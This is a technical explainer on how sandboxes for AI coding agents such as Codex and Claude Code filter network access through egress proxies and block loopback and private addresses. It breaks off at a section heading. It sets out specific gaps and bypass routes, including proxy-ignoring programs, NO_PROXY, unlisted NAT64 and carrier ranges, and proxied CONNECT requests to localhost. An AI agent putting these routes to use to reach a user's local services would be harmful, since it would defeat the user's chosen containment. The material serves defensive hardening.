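# Blocking loopback and private-network access from sandboxed AI agents

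## How a sandboxed agent's network request is handled

A command-running AI agent is a program that uses a language model and works by running commands on a computer. It reads and edits a project's files, installs software, runs tests and acts on the results. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can confine these commands in a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits which files and network destinations the commands can reach. Even when the user has allowed access to the public internet, such sandboxes often refuse connections to the user's own machine and to private networks, largely because of the route a request takes out of the sandbox.

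Without a sandbox, an agent's commands run with roughly the same rights as the user. A language model chooses those commands partly based on text it has just read, some of which may be hostile. In a prompt injection, text the agent reads steers it into following someone else's instructions. For example, a comment in a downloaded file might tell it to upload the user's keys. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company's network boundary is meant to stop an agent in that situation from leaking sensitive information or downloading malware. Malicious packages are a separate danger, because installing a software library can run its author's code on the machine without anyone tricking the model. An agent can also make a mistake, such as running a clean-up script against the wrong database. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists accidental access to local services among the reasons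 for blocking local destinations by default.

The older safeguard was to ask the user before each command. Anthropic argues that people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, and reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure measures convenience rather than safety, and with fewer prompts, safety depends more on the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that, by default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including the folders that usually hold cloud credentials and SSH login keys. Unless the user blocks access to those folders, the network rules must keep a stolen key from being sent off the computer.

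### The path of one request

Suppose the agent runs `pip install requests` to download a Python library. Pip has to reach `pypi.org`, which is a hostname, a readable name for a machine or service. The network uses IP addresses, which are numerical labels such as 127.0.0.1 (an address by which a machine reaches itself). A DNS lookup turns a hostname into one or more addresses. A port is a number that identifies one service at an address. Encrypted web traffic normally goes to port 443, while a database on the same machine might listen on port 5432. Without a sandbox, pip would look up `pypi.org` and connect to port 443 at whatever address the lookup returned.

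Many sandboxes put an egress proxy in between. This is a program, usually outside the sandbox, that receives the sandbox's outbound requests, checks them against rules and makes the allowed connections itself. The request then goes roughly like this:

1. The program pip reads the proxy's address from a setting in its environment and connects there instead of to `pypi.org`. In Codex the default is port 3128 on 127.0.0.1. It sends an HTTP CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443 and carry the traffic in both directions.
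2. The proxy compares the hostname with the allowlist, the list of destinations that sandboxed commands may reach. If a rule denies the name, or no rule allows it, the request ends here.
3. The proxy looks up the name in DNS and, in Codex, checks what kind of address the lookup returned.
4. If the address passes, the proxy connects to it and relays the data. Otherwise it refuses and pip reports an error.

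Software that does not use HTTP can connect through SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol. Codex runs a second listener for it by default. The workflow company Union describes the same arrangement in *Networking*, where its own sandbox gives each command one HTTP proxy and one SOCKS5 proxy and applies the same rules to both. Otherwise, a program could escape a rule by switching protocol.

The second step depends on how the user writes the rules. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an exact hostname matches only itself, `*.example.com` matches the subdomains but not `example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches both. A deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Codex ignores capitalization and trailing dots when it compares hostnames. With no allow rules, the proxy blocks every domain. Claude Code also starts with an empty list, but it asks the user the first time a command needs a new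 domain. Even a simple task can need several entries. Union's ready-made list for installing Python packages, for example, covers `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` and the other subdomains of `pythonhosted.org`.

The third step exists because an allowlist contains hostnames, but a connection goes to an IP address. Whoever controls a domain's DNS records can point it to any address, including a non-public one. Codex therefore refuses even an allowlisted hostname if the lookup fails, times out or returns a non-public address. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort", and an attacker can sometimes exploit the gap between the lookup and the connection.

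Once the connection is open, the proxy may be able to read very little of what passes through it, because web traffic on port 443 is encrypted between the command and the remote site. Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested hostname against the allowlist and does not decrypt the traffic. Such a proxy controls where data goes but not what is sent. Anthropic's claim that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" is therefore too strong, since an allowed site that accepts uploads can also receive stolen files. OpenAI is more careful and warns that domain rules do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

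The error can help administrators tell how a request was blocked. Union's HTTP proxy returns status code 403 (Forbidden) when it blocks a request. When the sandbox has no network at all, a command may fail earlier, while looking up the hostname. In the blog post *codex sandbox agent authorization*, for example, the download tool curl fails inside Codex's macOS sandbox with "Could not resolve host". Administrators can also check the proxy's allow and deny events, which Codex can export as logs, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains.

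### Why the proxy sits outside

A proxy needs its own network connection, which the sandbox denies to the commands inside it. In Union's remote sandboxes, if the user blocks networking for a whole session and then allows a few hosts for one command, the command still fails because its proxy "has nowhere to dial out from". Hostile code could also tamper more easily with a proxy inside the sandbox, whereas a proxy outside can keep the rules, and any prompts to the user, beyond the code's reach. Claude Code connects the sandbox to the outside proxy through a Unix domain socket, which lets programs on the same machine communicate without using the network.

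A proxy running on the user's laptop can reach whatever the laptop can, including a database listening on the laptop, a printer on the home network or an internal company site. If the proxy connected to any address a command requested, the command could reach them too, a problem known as server-side request forgery. The block on local addresses belongs in the proxy because the sandbox has already cut off the command's direct network access, and the proxy would otherwise restore part of it.

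### Proxy variables and operating-system rules

The proxy's rules apply only if the command uses the proxy. Commands are usually directed to it through environment variables, which are named settings that a program inherits when it starts. `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` give the address of the HTTP proxy, and `ALL_PROXY` commonly gives the address of the SOCKS5 proxy. Common tools such as pip and curl follow these settings, but programs don't have to. A program that opens its own connection without reading them bypasses the proxy's rules.

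In *Networking*, Union calls its allow and deny lists a "guardrail for honest clients" and names raw network connections and direct DNS queries as ways around them. For untrusted code, it recommends turning the network off and copying in the data that the code needs beforehand. That advice is sound for a sandbox that depends on the variables alone, but it works less well for an agent that has to install packages halfway through a task.

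The stronger method adds an operating-system rule that leaves the proxy as the only way out. A program can still ignore the proxy variables, but its direct connection will fail. OpenAI published the first version of its proxy, *codex-network-proxy* (2026), in January. A code change on 10 February (OpenAI, 2026) added more proxy variables and tightened the rules for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, so that traffic must go through the proxy's address. If the variables are malformed, the rules block traffic.

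Some DNS tools ignore proxy variables and send their queries directly to a DNS server. According to the notes on a later fix in OpenAI's *network-proxy*, the proxy-only Seatbelt rule on macOS blocked those queries, which broke the tools. With proxy variables alone, the queries would have gone out unfiltered. The fix permits direct DNS traffic only for users who turn on `allow_local_binding`, the setting that disables Codex's local block.

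According to the same notes, Codex keeps private and link-local address ranges in `NO_PROXY`, a variable that lists destinations a program should contact directly. A program that follows this setting may therefore bypass the proxy when it requests one of those addresses by number, so the operating-system rule has to block the request. Blocking local access requires both the proxy's check for requests that go through it and the sandbox's rule for those that do not.

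The Linux sandbox achieves a similar result differently. A guide on the documentation platform Mintlify, not OpenAI's own site, describes a Codex sandbox that has its own network namespace (a separate set of network interfaces), passes connections to the proxy over Unix sockets and then prevents commands from creating new sockets. Protection varies more on Windows, where OpenAI describes an "elevated" mode that can use firewall rules and a fallback mode with weaker network isolation.

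Even a strict operating-system rule covers only what runs inside the sandbox. That includes scripts and other programs that a command starts, but not connectors to other apps, browser tools or commands that the user has approved to run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user sets `failIfUnavailable`. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command whose policy the system cannot enforce. Codex's default is safer for anyone who relies on the sandbox to block local network access.

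### The three network states in Codex

Codex has one switch for giving commands network access and another for filtering that access through the proxy. Both are off by default, and turning on one does not turn on the other. OpenAI therefore distinguishes three outcomes: no network access, unfiltered access, and access filtered by the proxy.

| Network access | Proxy | Request to a public site | Request to the user's machine or private network |
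|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Fails | Fails |
| On | Off | Connects directly | Connects directly if the destination is reachable |
| On | On | Goes through the domain rules | Fails by default, unless the user has opened it |

Only the last row has a rule that blocks local destinations while leaving public ones available. In the first row, local requests fail because all requests fail. The middle row needs the most care, because a developer who sets `network_access = true` to install a package, and changes nothing else, gives every sandboxed command unrestricted outbound access without the proxy's protection of local services. Union's sandbox has the same problem in its "open" mode, which turns off the guard on internal addresses and requires the user to list the sensitive ones by hand.

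Company administrators can also use managed settings to start filtered networking, even if the user has not turned on the proxy switch. These settings cannot enable network access if the active sandbox disables it.

OpenAI has been moving these controls into permission profiles, which are named policies that combine file and network rules and were still in beta in July 2026. The setting names change, but `enabled = true` in a profile's network section still opens the network without starting the proxy by itself. OpenAI says that Codex then uses "full network behavior by default", and therefore advises adding domain rules to most profiles. Users cannot combine profiles with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains a `sandbox_mode` line, Codex normally ignores the default profile and applies the older settings, so the profile's domain list may have no effect.

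Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party collection, lists no change to the three states in its entries for 27 October to 18 November 2026. Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, moved the sandbox documentation to permission profiles. Anyone checking an existing installation should therefore first find out which of the two systems is in force, and then whether the proxy is running.

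## Which addresses count as local or private

When Codex's proxy filters traffic, it has to tell from the address alone whether a destination is local. OpenAI describes the blocked addresses in one place as "loopback, link-local, and private destinations" and in another as "non-public". The second description covers more addresses and is closer to what Codex's code does.

### The special ranges

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, written as four eight-bit numbers from 0 to 255, called octets. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, written as groups of hexadecimal digits with `::` in place of a run of zeros. The number after a slash shows how many leading bits are fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 means every address whose first octet is 10.

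The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps a registry of special-purpose address blocks for each version of the Internet Protocol (IP). *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* and *IPv6 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2006), which IANA last updated in October 2025, cite the RFC that defines each block. RFCs are the numbered series in which internet engineers publish standards. The registries also record whether a block is "globally reachable", meaning that traffic to it can travel beyond one organisation's or operator's network.

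| Kind of address | IPv4 | IPv6 | Defining documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 | RFC 1122; RFC 4291 |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | RFC 3927; RFC 4291 |
| Private | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 ("unique local") | RFC 1918; RFC 4193 |
| Shared carrier | 100.64.0.0/10 | None | RFC 6598 |
| Unspecified | 0.0.0.0, within 0.0.0.0/8 | :: | RFC 791 and 1122; RFC 4291 |
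| Reserved | 192.0.0.0/24, 240.0.0.0/4 | 2001::/23, apart from some smaller blocks inside it | RFC 6890; RFC 2928 |
| Documentation and testing | 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24, 203.0.113.0/24, 198.18.0.0/15 | 2001:db8::/32, 3fff::/20, 2001:2::/48 | RFC 5737 and 2544; RFC 3849, 9637 and 5180 |

Traffic to a loopback address never leaves the machine. Most software uses only 127.0.0.1, but *Special Use IPv4 Addresses* (Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) assigns all of 127.0.0.0/8 to loopback. A filter that blocks only 127.0.0.1 therefore misses 127.0.0.2, which also reaches the local machine on Linux.

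Link-local addresses work between machines on the same network link, according to IANA's *Special-Use IPv4 Addresses* (2002), and routers do not forward traffic to them. Machines can give themselves such an address without central configuration. Cloud providers put their metadata service at a fixed link-local address so that every virtual machine can find it in the same place.

Private addresses are for networks inside an organisation or a home. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) set aside the three IPv4 blocks and explained that internal networks could reuse the same addresses, because outsiders see only the gateways. For example, 10.0.0.5 may be a payroll server in one office and a printer in another, so the address doesn't indicate how sensitive the service is.

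Internet providers use the shared carrier range between their customers' routers and their own address-translation equipment, which lets many customers share one public address. A machine can use the unspecified address, 0.0.0.0, as a source address before it has one of its own, but IANA's registry lists it as an invalid destination.

### Checking an address against a range

To check whether an address belongs to a range, a program compares the fixed bits. The private range 172.16.0.0/12 fixes twelve of them: all eight bits of the first octet and the top four of the second. The first octet must therefore be 172, and the second decides the rest:

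| Address | Second octet in binary | Top four bits | Inside 172.16.0.0/12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172.16.0.0 | 0001 0000 | 0001 | Yes, the first address |
| 172.20.5.9 | 0001 0100 | 0001 | Yes |
| 172.31.255.255 | 0001 1111 | 0001 | Yes, the last address |
| 172.32.0.1 | 0010 0000 | 0010 | No |

Codex has a small function that checks whether an address is in a given range. It builds a mask with a one for each fixed bit and a zero for each free bit, then clears the free bits in both the address and the start of the range and compares the results. For 172.16.0.0/12, the mask is 255.240.0.0. The address 172.20.5.9 becomes 172.16.0.0, which matches the start of the range, while 172.32.0.1 becomes 172.32.0.0 and is therefore outside it.

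*IPv4 Private Address Space and Filtering*, from ARIN, the registry that hands out addresses in North America, warns that only some addresses starting with 172 or 192 are private and that neighbouring blocks belong to ordinary internet users. Blocking everything that starts with 172 would therefore cut off public websites, while blocking only 172.16.0.0/16 would leave open 172.17.0.0/16, which Docker usually gives to containers on a developer's own machine.

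### The ranges in Codex's classifier

Zerobox, an independent sandboxing tool built on Codex's sandbox code, republishes the proxy as a separate package. The address checks in version 0.3.1 of that package cover the same ranges as the checks OpenAI added to its `openai/codex` repository in January 2026. The two copies differ in other ways, such as how they read an IPv6 address that includes a network interface's name. Zerobox does not identify the Codex release it copied, so the list below applies to these two versions, and a later Codex release may have changed it.

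An IPv4 address counts as non-public if it matches any of fourteen tests. Codex takes six of them from the standard library of Rust, the programming language it uses:

- loopback, 127.0.0.0/8
- the three private ranges, as one test
- link-local, 169.254.0.0/16
- the unspecified address, 0.0.0.0
- multicast, 224.0.0.0/4, where one address stands for a group of machines
- broadcast, 255.255.255.255, which addresses every machine on the local network

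The other eight use the mask function, because Rust had no stable built-in check for some of these ranges. They cover 0.0.0.0/8, the shared carrier range, 192.0.0.0/24, 240.0.0.0/4, the three documentation blocks and the benchmarking block, 198.18.0.0/15. Some tests overlap. For example, the unspecified address is in 0.0.0.0/8, and the broadcast address is in 240.0.0.0/4.

Together the tests cover about 593 million addresses, or 14% of all IPv4 addresses. Multicast and 240.0.0.0/4 make up nine-tenths of the addresses covered, and a developer's command would rarely need to connect to either.

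The benchmarking block is more likely to cause false alarms. Some proxy clients, such as Clash in its "fake-IP" mode, answer DNS lookups with placeholder addresses from 198.18.0.0/15 and work out the real destination later. On a laptop set up this way, Codex's check would treat a public website as non-public.

### IPv4 addresses inside IPv6

An IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address in several ways. In the most common, the "IPv4-mapped" form, 10.0.0.1 becomes ::ffff:10.0.0.1. A mapped address can get past a filter that blocks the original, as happened with a proxy at the network company Cloudflare. The proxy kept separate deny lists for IPv4 and IPv6, and it compared a mapped 10.0.0.1 with the IPv6 list because the address had arrived in an IPv6 field. Nothing on that list matched, so the proxy accepted a private address. Cloudflare fixed the bug and found no evidence that anyone had exploited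 it.

Codex avoids this mistake by first converting the IPv6 address to IPv4, if Rust can, and running the fourteen IPv4 checks on the result. The tests that accompany the code confirm that it refuses ::ffff:127.0.0.1 and ::ffff:10.0.0.1 but accepts the public address ::ffff:8.8.8.8. The conversion also handles an older form without the `ffff`, so it turns the IPv6 loopback address, ::1, into 0.0.0.1. That address falls in 0.0.0.0/8, so Codex would refuse it even without its separate loopback check.

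For all other IPv6 addresses, Codex checks for loopback, unspecified, multicast, unique local and link-local addresses. According to a comment in the code, the aim is to treat anything that "isn't globally routable" as local. The checks fall short of that aim because they omit the documentation blocks, the benchmarking block and 5f00::/16, which network operators use for internal routing. IANA marks all of these as not globally reachable.

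Most of these omissions matter little, since documentation addresses normally don't reach any machine. The omission of 64:ff9b:1::/48 matters more. Some networks have a NAT64 gateway, which lets IPv6-only machines reach IPv4 services through IPv6 addresses that contain the IPv4 address. IANA lists this range for such translation and marks it as not globally reachable. An operator could use it to represent 10.0.0.1 as 64:ff9b:1::a00:1. Rust does not convert that form back to IPv4, so Codex's classifier would treat the address as public, even though the gateway might deliver the request to a private machine.

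The better-known NAT64 range, 64:ff9b::/96, is less of a problem because RFC 6052 requires gateways to drop packets that use it for private IPv4 addresses. So the gap affects only networks with a particular kind of gateway, but closing it would take one more line of code. pkg.go.dev's *hostmatcher* (2026) documents a comparable filter from the code-hosting program Gitea, whose "private" class does include NAT64 ranges.

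### Docker's shorter list

Docker runs AI agents in small virtual machines and filters their web traffic through a proxy on the user's computer. Docker's *Network policies*, which covers the older `docker sandbox` command, lists eight ranges that the proxy blocks by default. The IPv4 ranges are 127.0.0.0/8, 169.254.0.0/16 and the three private blocks, and the IPv6 ranges are ::1, fc00::/7 and fe80::/10. Like Codex, Docker checks the address after the DNS lookup.

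Docker's five IPv4 ranges contain about 35 million addresses, compared with 593 million in Codex's. Most of the difference is multicast and reserved space. Of the ranges Docker omits, only 0.0.0.0/8 and the shared carrier range matter in practice. Docker also lists no range for IPv4-mapped addresses, so it protects against them only if the proxy converts them to IPv4 before checking them against the list.

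Codex starts from an empty allowlist, so a command still needs an allow rule to reach a local or private address misclassified as public. Docker's older sandbox permits everything its rules do not block, so by default commands can reach any local or private range missing from those rules.

The newer `sbx` tool narrows this difference. According to Docker's *Local policy*, the Balanced preset denies all destinations except a list of common development sites, and the Open preset allows all outbound traffic.

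### Metadata services and other hard cases

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all use 169.254.169.254 for their metadata services, but a cloud machine can also reach its provider's internal services at other addresses. The table shows how Codex's classifier and the default list in Docker's older sandbox treat the main addresses.

| Service | Address | Kind of address | Codex | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
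| AWS, Google Cloud and Azure metadata | 169.254.169.254 | Link-local | Non-public | Blocked |
| AWS metadata over IPv6 | fd00:ec2::254 | Unique local | Non-public | Blocked |
| Alibaba Cloud metadata | 100.100.100.200 | Shared carrier | Non-public | Not on the list |
| Azure platform services | 168.63.129.16 | Ordinary public | Public | Not on the list |

A filter that covered only link-local ranges would not block the AWS IPv6 address, which belongs to fc00::/7. That range contains every address whose first seven bits are 1111110, and the AWS address starts with the hexadecimal digits `fd`, or 11111101 in binary.

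Alibaba's metadata address, 100.100.100.200, is in the shared carrier range, 100.64.0.0/10, so a list of blocked private ranges needs to include that range to cover it. A /10 range fixes the first octet and the top two bits of the second. Both addresses start with 100, and their second octets, 64 (01000000) and 100 (01100100), both start with 01. Codex refuses the address. Docker claims that its default policy blocks "cloud metadata services", but that claim is too broad because its list omits 100.64.0.0/10.

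The same range also matters outside Alibaba Cloud. Tailscale, a service that joins a team's computers into one private network, gives each computer an address in 100.64.0.0/10, so a colleague's laptop or a test database may be at an address such as 100.101.102.103. Codex treats the range as non-public, but Docker's default list does not cover it. Docker users who run Tailscale on the same machine should add the range with the `--block-cidr` option.

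Linux and macOS usually treat a connection to 0.0.0.0 as a connection to the machine itself, even though the registry lists that address as an invalid destination. A request to port 5432 at 0.0.0.0 can therefore reach a local database without using the name localhost or any address that starts with 127. Codex checks for 0.0.0.0 twice, once as the unspecified address and once as part of 0.0.0.0/8. Docker's published list doesn't include it, so Docker's proxy would need some other check to block it.

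### Internal services at public addresses

Codex's classifier does not flag Azure's 168.63.129.16 as local or private because Microsoft chose the address from ordinary public space. Azure virtual machines use it to contact the platform for DNS, health checks and the software agent that manages the machine. For security purposes it is an internal service, but rules based on the standard ranges will not identify it as one.

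Cloudflare's service for reaching a company's private applications is another example. When an employee's computer looks up one of these applications by name, Cloudflare first returns a stand-in address, which it uses to direct the traffic. By default, these addresses used to come from the shared carrier range. The current IPv4 default is 172.64.128.0/20, which is part of Cloudflare's public space. It falls outside 172.16.0.0/12, where the second octet runs only from 16 to 31. Codex would have refused the old address but classifies the new one as public, even though the application behind it may not have changed.

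Cloudflare notes that the new range avoids Google Chrome's limits on web pages that contact local networks. This makes the application easier to use in a browser, but it also removes the signal Codex's check relies on.

Internal machines on older and larger networks often have public addresses. Some universities and companies obtained large blocks of public IPv4 addresses decades ago and still use them internally, behind a firewall that blocks outsiders. With IPv6, this is normal at home too. A printer may have a globally routable IPv6 address, and only the router's firewall prevents strangers from reaching it. An agent's proxy on the same home network is already behind that firewall, so the firewall doesn't stop it from reaching the printer.

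The classifier therefore checks whether an address belongs to a block that the public internet does not normally route. This works well for databases on a developer's laptop, most office networks and the usual metadata address. It does not show whether a service is meant to receive requests only from insiders. An administrator has to supply that information, starting with the allowlist. In Codex, a global `*` rule allows any public host that no other rule denies, including Azure's platform address and internal applications at public addresses. A short list of named sites would normally exclude them.

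Administrators who need broad access can deny the known exceptions, but Docker and Codex match deny rules differently. Docker's `--block-cidr` checks the resolved address, so a rule for 168.63.129.16/32 also blocks hostnames that resolve to it. In Codex, a deny rule for 168.63.129.16 blocks requests that use the IP address itself, but a hostname that resolves to it would not match. A firewall rule can block those connections too. On Azure, it should cover only the proxy's web traffic, because blocking the address for the whole machine can break DNS and the management agent.

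## Which machine "localhost" refers to

Any address in 127.0.0.0/8 is loopback, but which machine answers depends on where the connection is opened. If a sandboxed command opens it directly, the connection stays in the command's own network environment. If the command asks the egress proxy to connect, the connection stays on the computer where the proxy runs. `localhost:5432` can therefore lead to two different databases.

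Suppose a developer's laptop runs a PostgreSQL database on port 5432 at 127.0.0.1, and the agent runs a test suite that expects a database at `localhost:5432`. According to Anthropic, most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, so the test suite will normally connect directly. Another program in the sandbox, such as a hostile package, could send the proxy a CONNECT request for the same destination and connect to the database through the tunnel. The table shows which database would respond in each case.

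| Sandbox | Direct connection to `localhost:5432` | Through the proxy, if its rules allow the request |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, with its own network namespace | One that the command started inside the sandbox, if any | The laptop's database |
| macOS, with Seatbelt | None by default, or the laptop's database if the user opens loopback | The laptop's database |
| Docker's older sandbox, a virtual machine | One running inside the sandbox, if any | None, because the proxy carries only web traffic |

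### Linux: a loopback of its own

Programs on a Linux machine normally share one set of network interfaces, including one loopback interface. A network namespace gives a group of processes a separate set, with its own ports. Its loopback interface connects only processes in that namespace. On Linux, including Linux running inside Windows through WSL2, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a namespace with no connection to the user's network.

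A direct connection to `localhost:5432` therefore never reaches the laptop's database. If the test suite has started its own database, the connection reaches that one instead. Otherwise it fails, usually with "connection refused", the same error the developer would see if the laptop's database had crashed.

The proxy runs outside the namespace, so a CONNECT request for `localhost:5432` can reach the laptop's database. Claude Code's proxy accepts the name `localhost` once the user adds it to the allowlist, and an entry without a port number opens every port on the laptop's loopback. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the proxy also accepts hosts that are not on the allowlist, unless a setting locks the list or a rule denies the host. According to Anthropic's description, this would let a proxied request for the laptop's `localhost` through without any rule for it.

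Codex's own namespace cuts commands off from its proxy, which listens on the laptop's 127.0.0.1. OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge (#11293)* reconnected them with a two-part bridge. One part listens on the sandbox's loopback and passes data to a Unix socket. The other, outside the sandbox, passes the data from that socket to the proxy. A command thus connects to 127.0.0.1 inside the sandbox and reaches the proxy at 127.0.0.1 on the laptop. If Codex finds no proxy address that it can route to, it blocks network access.

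According to OpenAI's *linux sandbox*, commands run in the separate namespace when network access is off or filtered by the proxy. If the user turns on network access without the proxy, the command shares the laptop's loopback, and the test suite's direct connection reaches the developer's real database. When the proxy is on, a rule that allows `localhost` affects only requests that go through the proxy. A driver that connects directly still reaches the sandbox's loopback.

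Network namespaces do not separate Unix sockets that appear as files. *Claude Code Sandbox*, by the software company makandra, relies on this when it recommends a Unix socket for reaching a local PostgreSQL database from the sandbox.

### macOS: one loopback for everything

Seatbelt controls which connections a process may make, but it doesn't give the process its own network. On a Mac, `localhost` therefore refers to the Mac itself for both a sandboxed command and the proxy.

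By default, Claude Code's Seatbelt rules block direct connections to anything except the sandbox proxy, so the test suite gets an error such as "Operation not permitted". If the user turns on `allowLocalBinding`, the same connection reaches the developer's database. Codex's filtered mode also forces traffic through the proxy unless the user allows local access. In either product, a proxied request reaches the developer's database if the proxy's rules allow it.

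Test suites often begin by deleting all the data in their database. With a private loopback, a suite with the wrong settings connects either to its own database or to none. On a Mac with loopback open, it may connect to the developer's working database and delete the data there.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container usually has its own network namespace, and a virtual machine has its own operating system and network interfaces. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that Docker's virtual machines for agents also have their own Docker daemon, the background program that runs containers. Docker's *Policies* says that the sandboxes are isolated from each other and from the host, the computer they run on. Two agents can therefore each run a database on port 5432 without a conflict, and neither will reach a database on the host by connecting directly to `localhost`.

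Because `localhost` cannot refer to the host from inside a container, Docker provides the name `host.docker.internal` for that purpose. In the older `docker sandbox` command, commands find the proxy at `host.docker.internal:3128`, although on the laptop itself the proxy listens on a temporary port with a different number. Commands can also use the name to ask for a web service on the laptop. Docker's proxy handles a request for `http://host.docker.internal:3000` like this:

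1. The command sends the request to the proxy on the laptop.
2. The proxy changes the hostname to `localhost`.
3. The proxy compares `localhost:3000` with its rules. By default it refuses, because the name resolves to a blocked loopback address.
4. If the user has added `localhost:3000` to the allowlist, the proxy connects to port 3000 on the laptop's loopback.

An allow rule for `host.docker.internal:3000` would have no effect, because the name has already changed to `localhost` when the proxy checks it. The user has to allow `localhost:3000` instead, even though a sandboxed command that connects directly to `localhost:3000` reaches a server inside the sandbox.

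This doesn't help the test suite reach PostgreSQL, which uses its own protocol. Docker's older sandbox blocks raw TCP, the kind of connection database drivers make, so the test suite can't reach the laptop's database even with an allow rule for port 5432. Docker's newer `sbx` tool lets users allow non-web TCP traffic by IP address and port (Docker's example is `10.1.2.3:22`). A similar rule for port 5432 could allow access to a database on an office server. A rule for `127.0.0.1:5432` would not let a direct connection to that address reach the laptop's database, because the connection never leaves the sandbox.

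### Listening and connecting

A program that offers a service claims a port at an address (called binding) and then listens for connections. A program that uses the service connects to that port. An operating system can control binding and connecting separately.

The command-line tool sandboxec does this with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access. In sandboxec's network rules, `b:8080` allows a command to listen on port 8080, and `c:443` allows it to connect to port 443. A test suite that starts a web server on port 3000 and then queries it would need `bc:3000`, because permission to listen does not include permission to connect. These rules specify a port but not an address, so `c:5432` would allow connections to a database on the laptop as well as one on the public internet.

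The two permissions also carry different risks. Connecting lets a command use services that other programs run, while listening lets other programs use a service that the command runs. If that service listens on 127.0.0.1, only programs that share its loopback can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, which here means all of the machine's IPv4 addresses, other computers may be able to connect too.

Anthropic warns about this second case on macOS, where `allowLocalBinding` also lets a command listen on addresses that other machines can reach. A hostile package could then serve the project's files to anyone on the same Wi-Fi network, unless a firewall blocked the incoming connections. The transfer would bypass the egress proxy, which handles only connections that start inside the sandbox.

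### Two settings with almost the same name

Claude Code's setting is `allowLocalBinding` and Codex's is `allow_local_binding`. Both names suggest listening, but both settings also affect connecting.

Older documentation for Claude Code's setting encouraged the narrow reading. brewpirate's *Network & Proxy*, a third-party copy, describes it as a macOS-only option that lets sandboxed commands "open local server ports". Anthropic's current documentation makes clear that, with the setting on, commands can also connect to any port on the Mac's `localhost`, including ports used by services unrelated to the task. The setting has no effect on Linux or WSL2.

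OpenAI defines Codex's setting by destination. Turning it on lifts the proxy's block on loopback, link-local and private destinations, so it also permits connections to machines other than the user's own.

On macOS, turning on Codex's `allow_local_binding` setting to reach a private server also changes where sandboxed commands may listen. According to the notes on the DNS fix in OpenAI's proxy, the setting's Seatbelt rule originally let programs bind only to `localhost`. OpenAI widened the rule because `dig`, a DNS lookup tool, may bind to other local addresses.

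| | Claude Code: `allowLocalBinding` | Codex: `allow_local_binding` |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | Off |
| Listening on macOS | Allows it | Allows it |
| Connecting to the user's loopback | Directly, on macOS only | Through the proxy, and also directly on macOS |
| Connecting to private networks | No effect, since the allowlist decides | Lifts the proxy's block |
| On Linux | No effect | Changes the proxy's check, while the sandbox's loopback stays private |

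Advice for one product can therefore be wrong for the other. A Linux developer who turns on Claude Code's setting in order to run a test server gains nothing, because the sandbox already allows it. If the same developer turns on Codex's setting, the proxy stops blocking access to the private network, which the test server didn't need.

### A test server on port 3000

Suppose the test suite starts a web server on port 3000, requests a page from `http://localhost:3000`, checks the reply and stops the server. The suite needs to listen on that port and connect to it, but it doesn't need any service on the user's machine.

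In Claude Code on Linux, a command can reach a server on port 3000 in the same sandbox without an exception, provided that the request stays inside the sandbox. A web client that follows `HTTP_PROXY` would instead send the request to the proxy, which would look for port 3000 on the laptop. The proxy might refuse the request or, if the user had allowed `localhost`, return a page from the user's own application. Claude Code avoids this by setting `NO_PROXY` so that commands connect to `localhost` directly. A client that ignores `NO_PROXY` can still query the wrong server.

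Anthropic describes the loopback in this sandbox as private to each command. If the agent starts the server with one command and runs the tests with another, the tests probably won't be able to connect to the server. The agent can avoid this by running both in the same command.

The example also works in Docker's virtual machine, because Docker allows communication that stays within the sandbox. The whole agent runs inside the virtual machine, so a server that one command leaves running should still be running when the next command starts.

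In Codex on Linux, the network mode determines whether the tests can reach the server and which loopback they use. When the proxy filters traffic, Codex applies a seccomp filter, which limits the requests a program can make to the Linux kernel. This filter allows IPv4 and IPv6 sockets, so the server and the tests can communicate over the sandbox's loopback. OpenAI does not list the same permission for its restricted mode, so the tests may fail when network access is off. With unfiltered access, the tests work but use the laptop's own loopback.

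On macOS, Claude Code blocks the test unless the user turns on `allowLocalBinding`. In March 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's Seatbelt rules for filtered sessions so that local servers could listen over both IPv4 and IPv6, while limiting traffic to loopback and the proxy. However, the later DNS notes describe listening in a configuration with `allow_local_binding` turned on, so a developer may still need that setting.

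Even when access is permitted, the shared loopback can cause problems on a Mac. If the developer's own application is already using port 3000, the test server cannot start there. A badly written test suite may then send its requests to the developer's application, and if those requests create or delete records, they will change its data.

A private loopback avoids this because the sandbox and the laptop can each use their own port 3000 at the same time. Neither the laptop's other programs nor other computers can reach the test server. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, this is true even if the server listens on 0.0.0.0, because none of the namespace's interfaces connects to the user's network. Allowing the agent to connect to `localhost` doesn't expose the laptop's services, because none of them listens on the sandbox's loopback. The drawback is that the developer cannot open the agent's web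 page in a browser on the laptop without running the server outside the sandbox or forwarding its port.

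## Why local destinations are blocked by default

A private loopback does not protect the laptop's services from requests sent through the egress proxy. Web developers have dealt with the same problem, server-side request forgery (SSRF), for years, and much of the case for blocking local destinations comes from their experience.

### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

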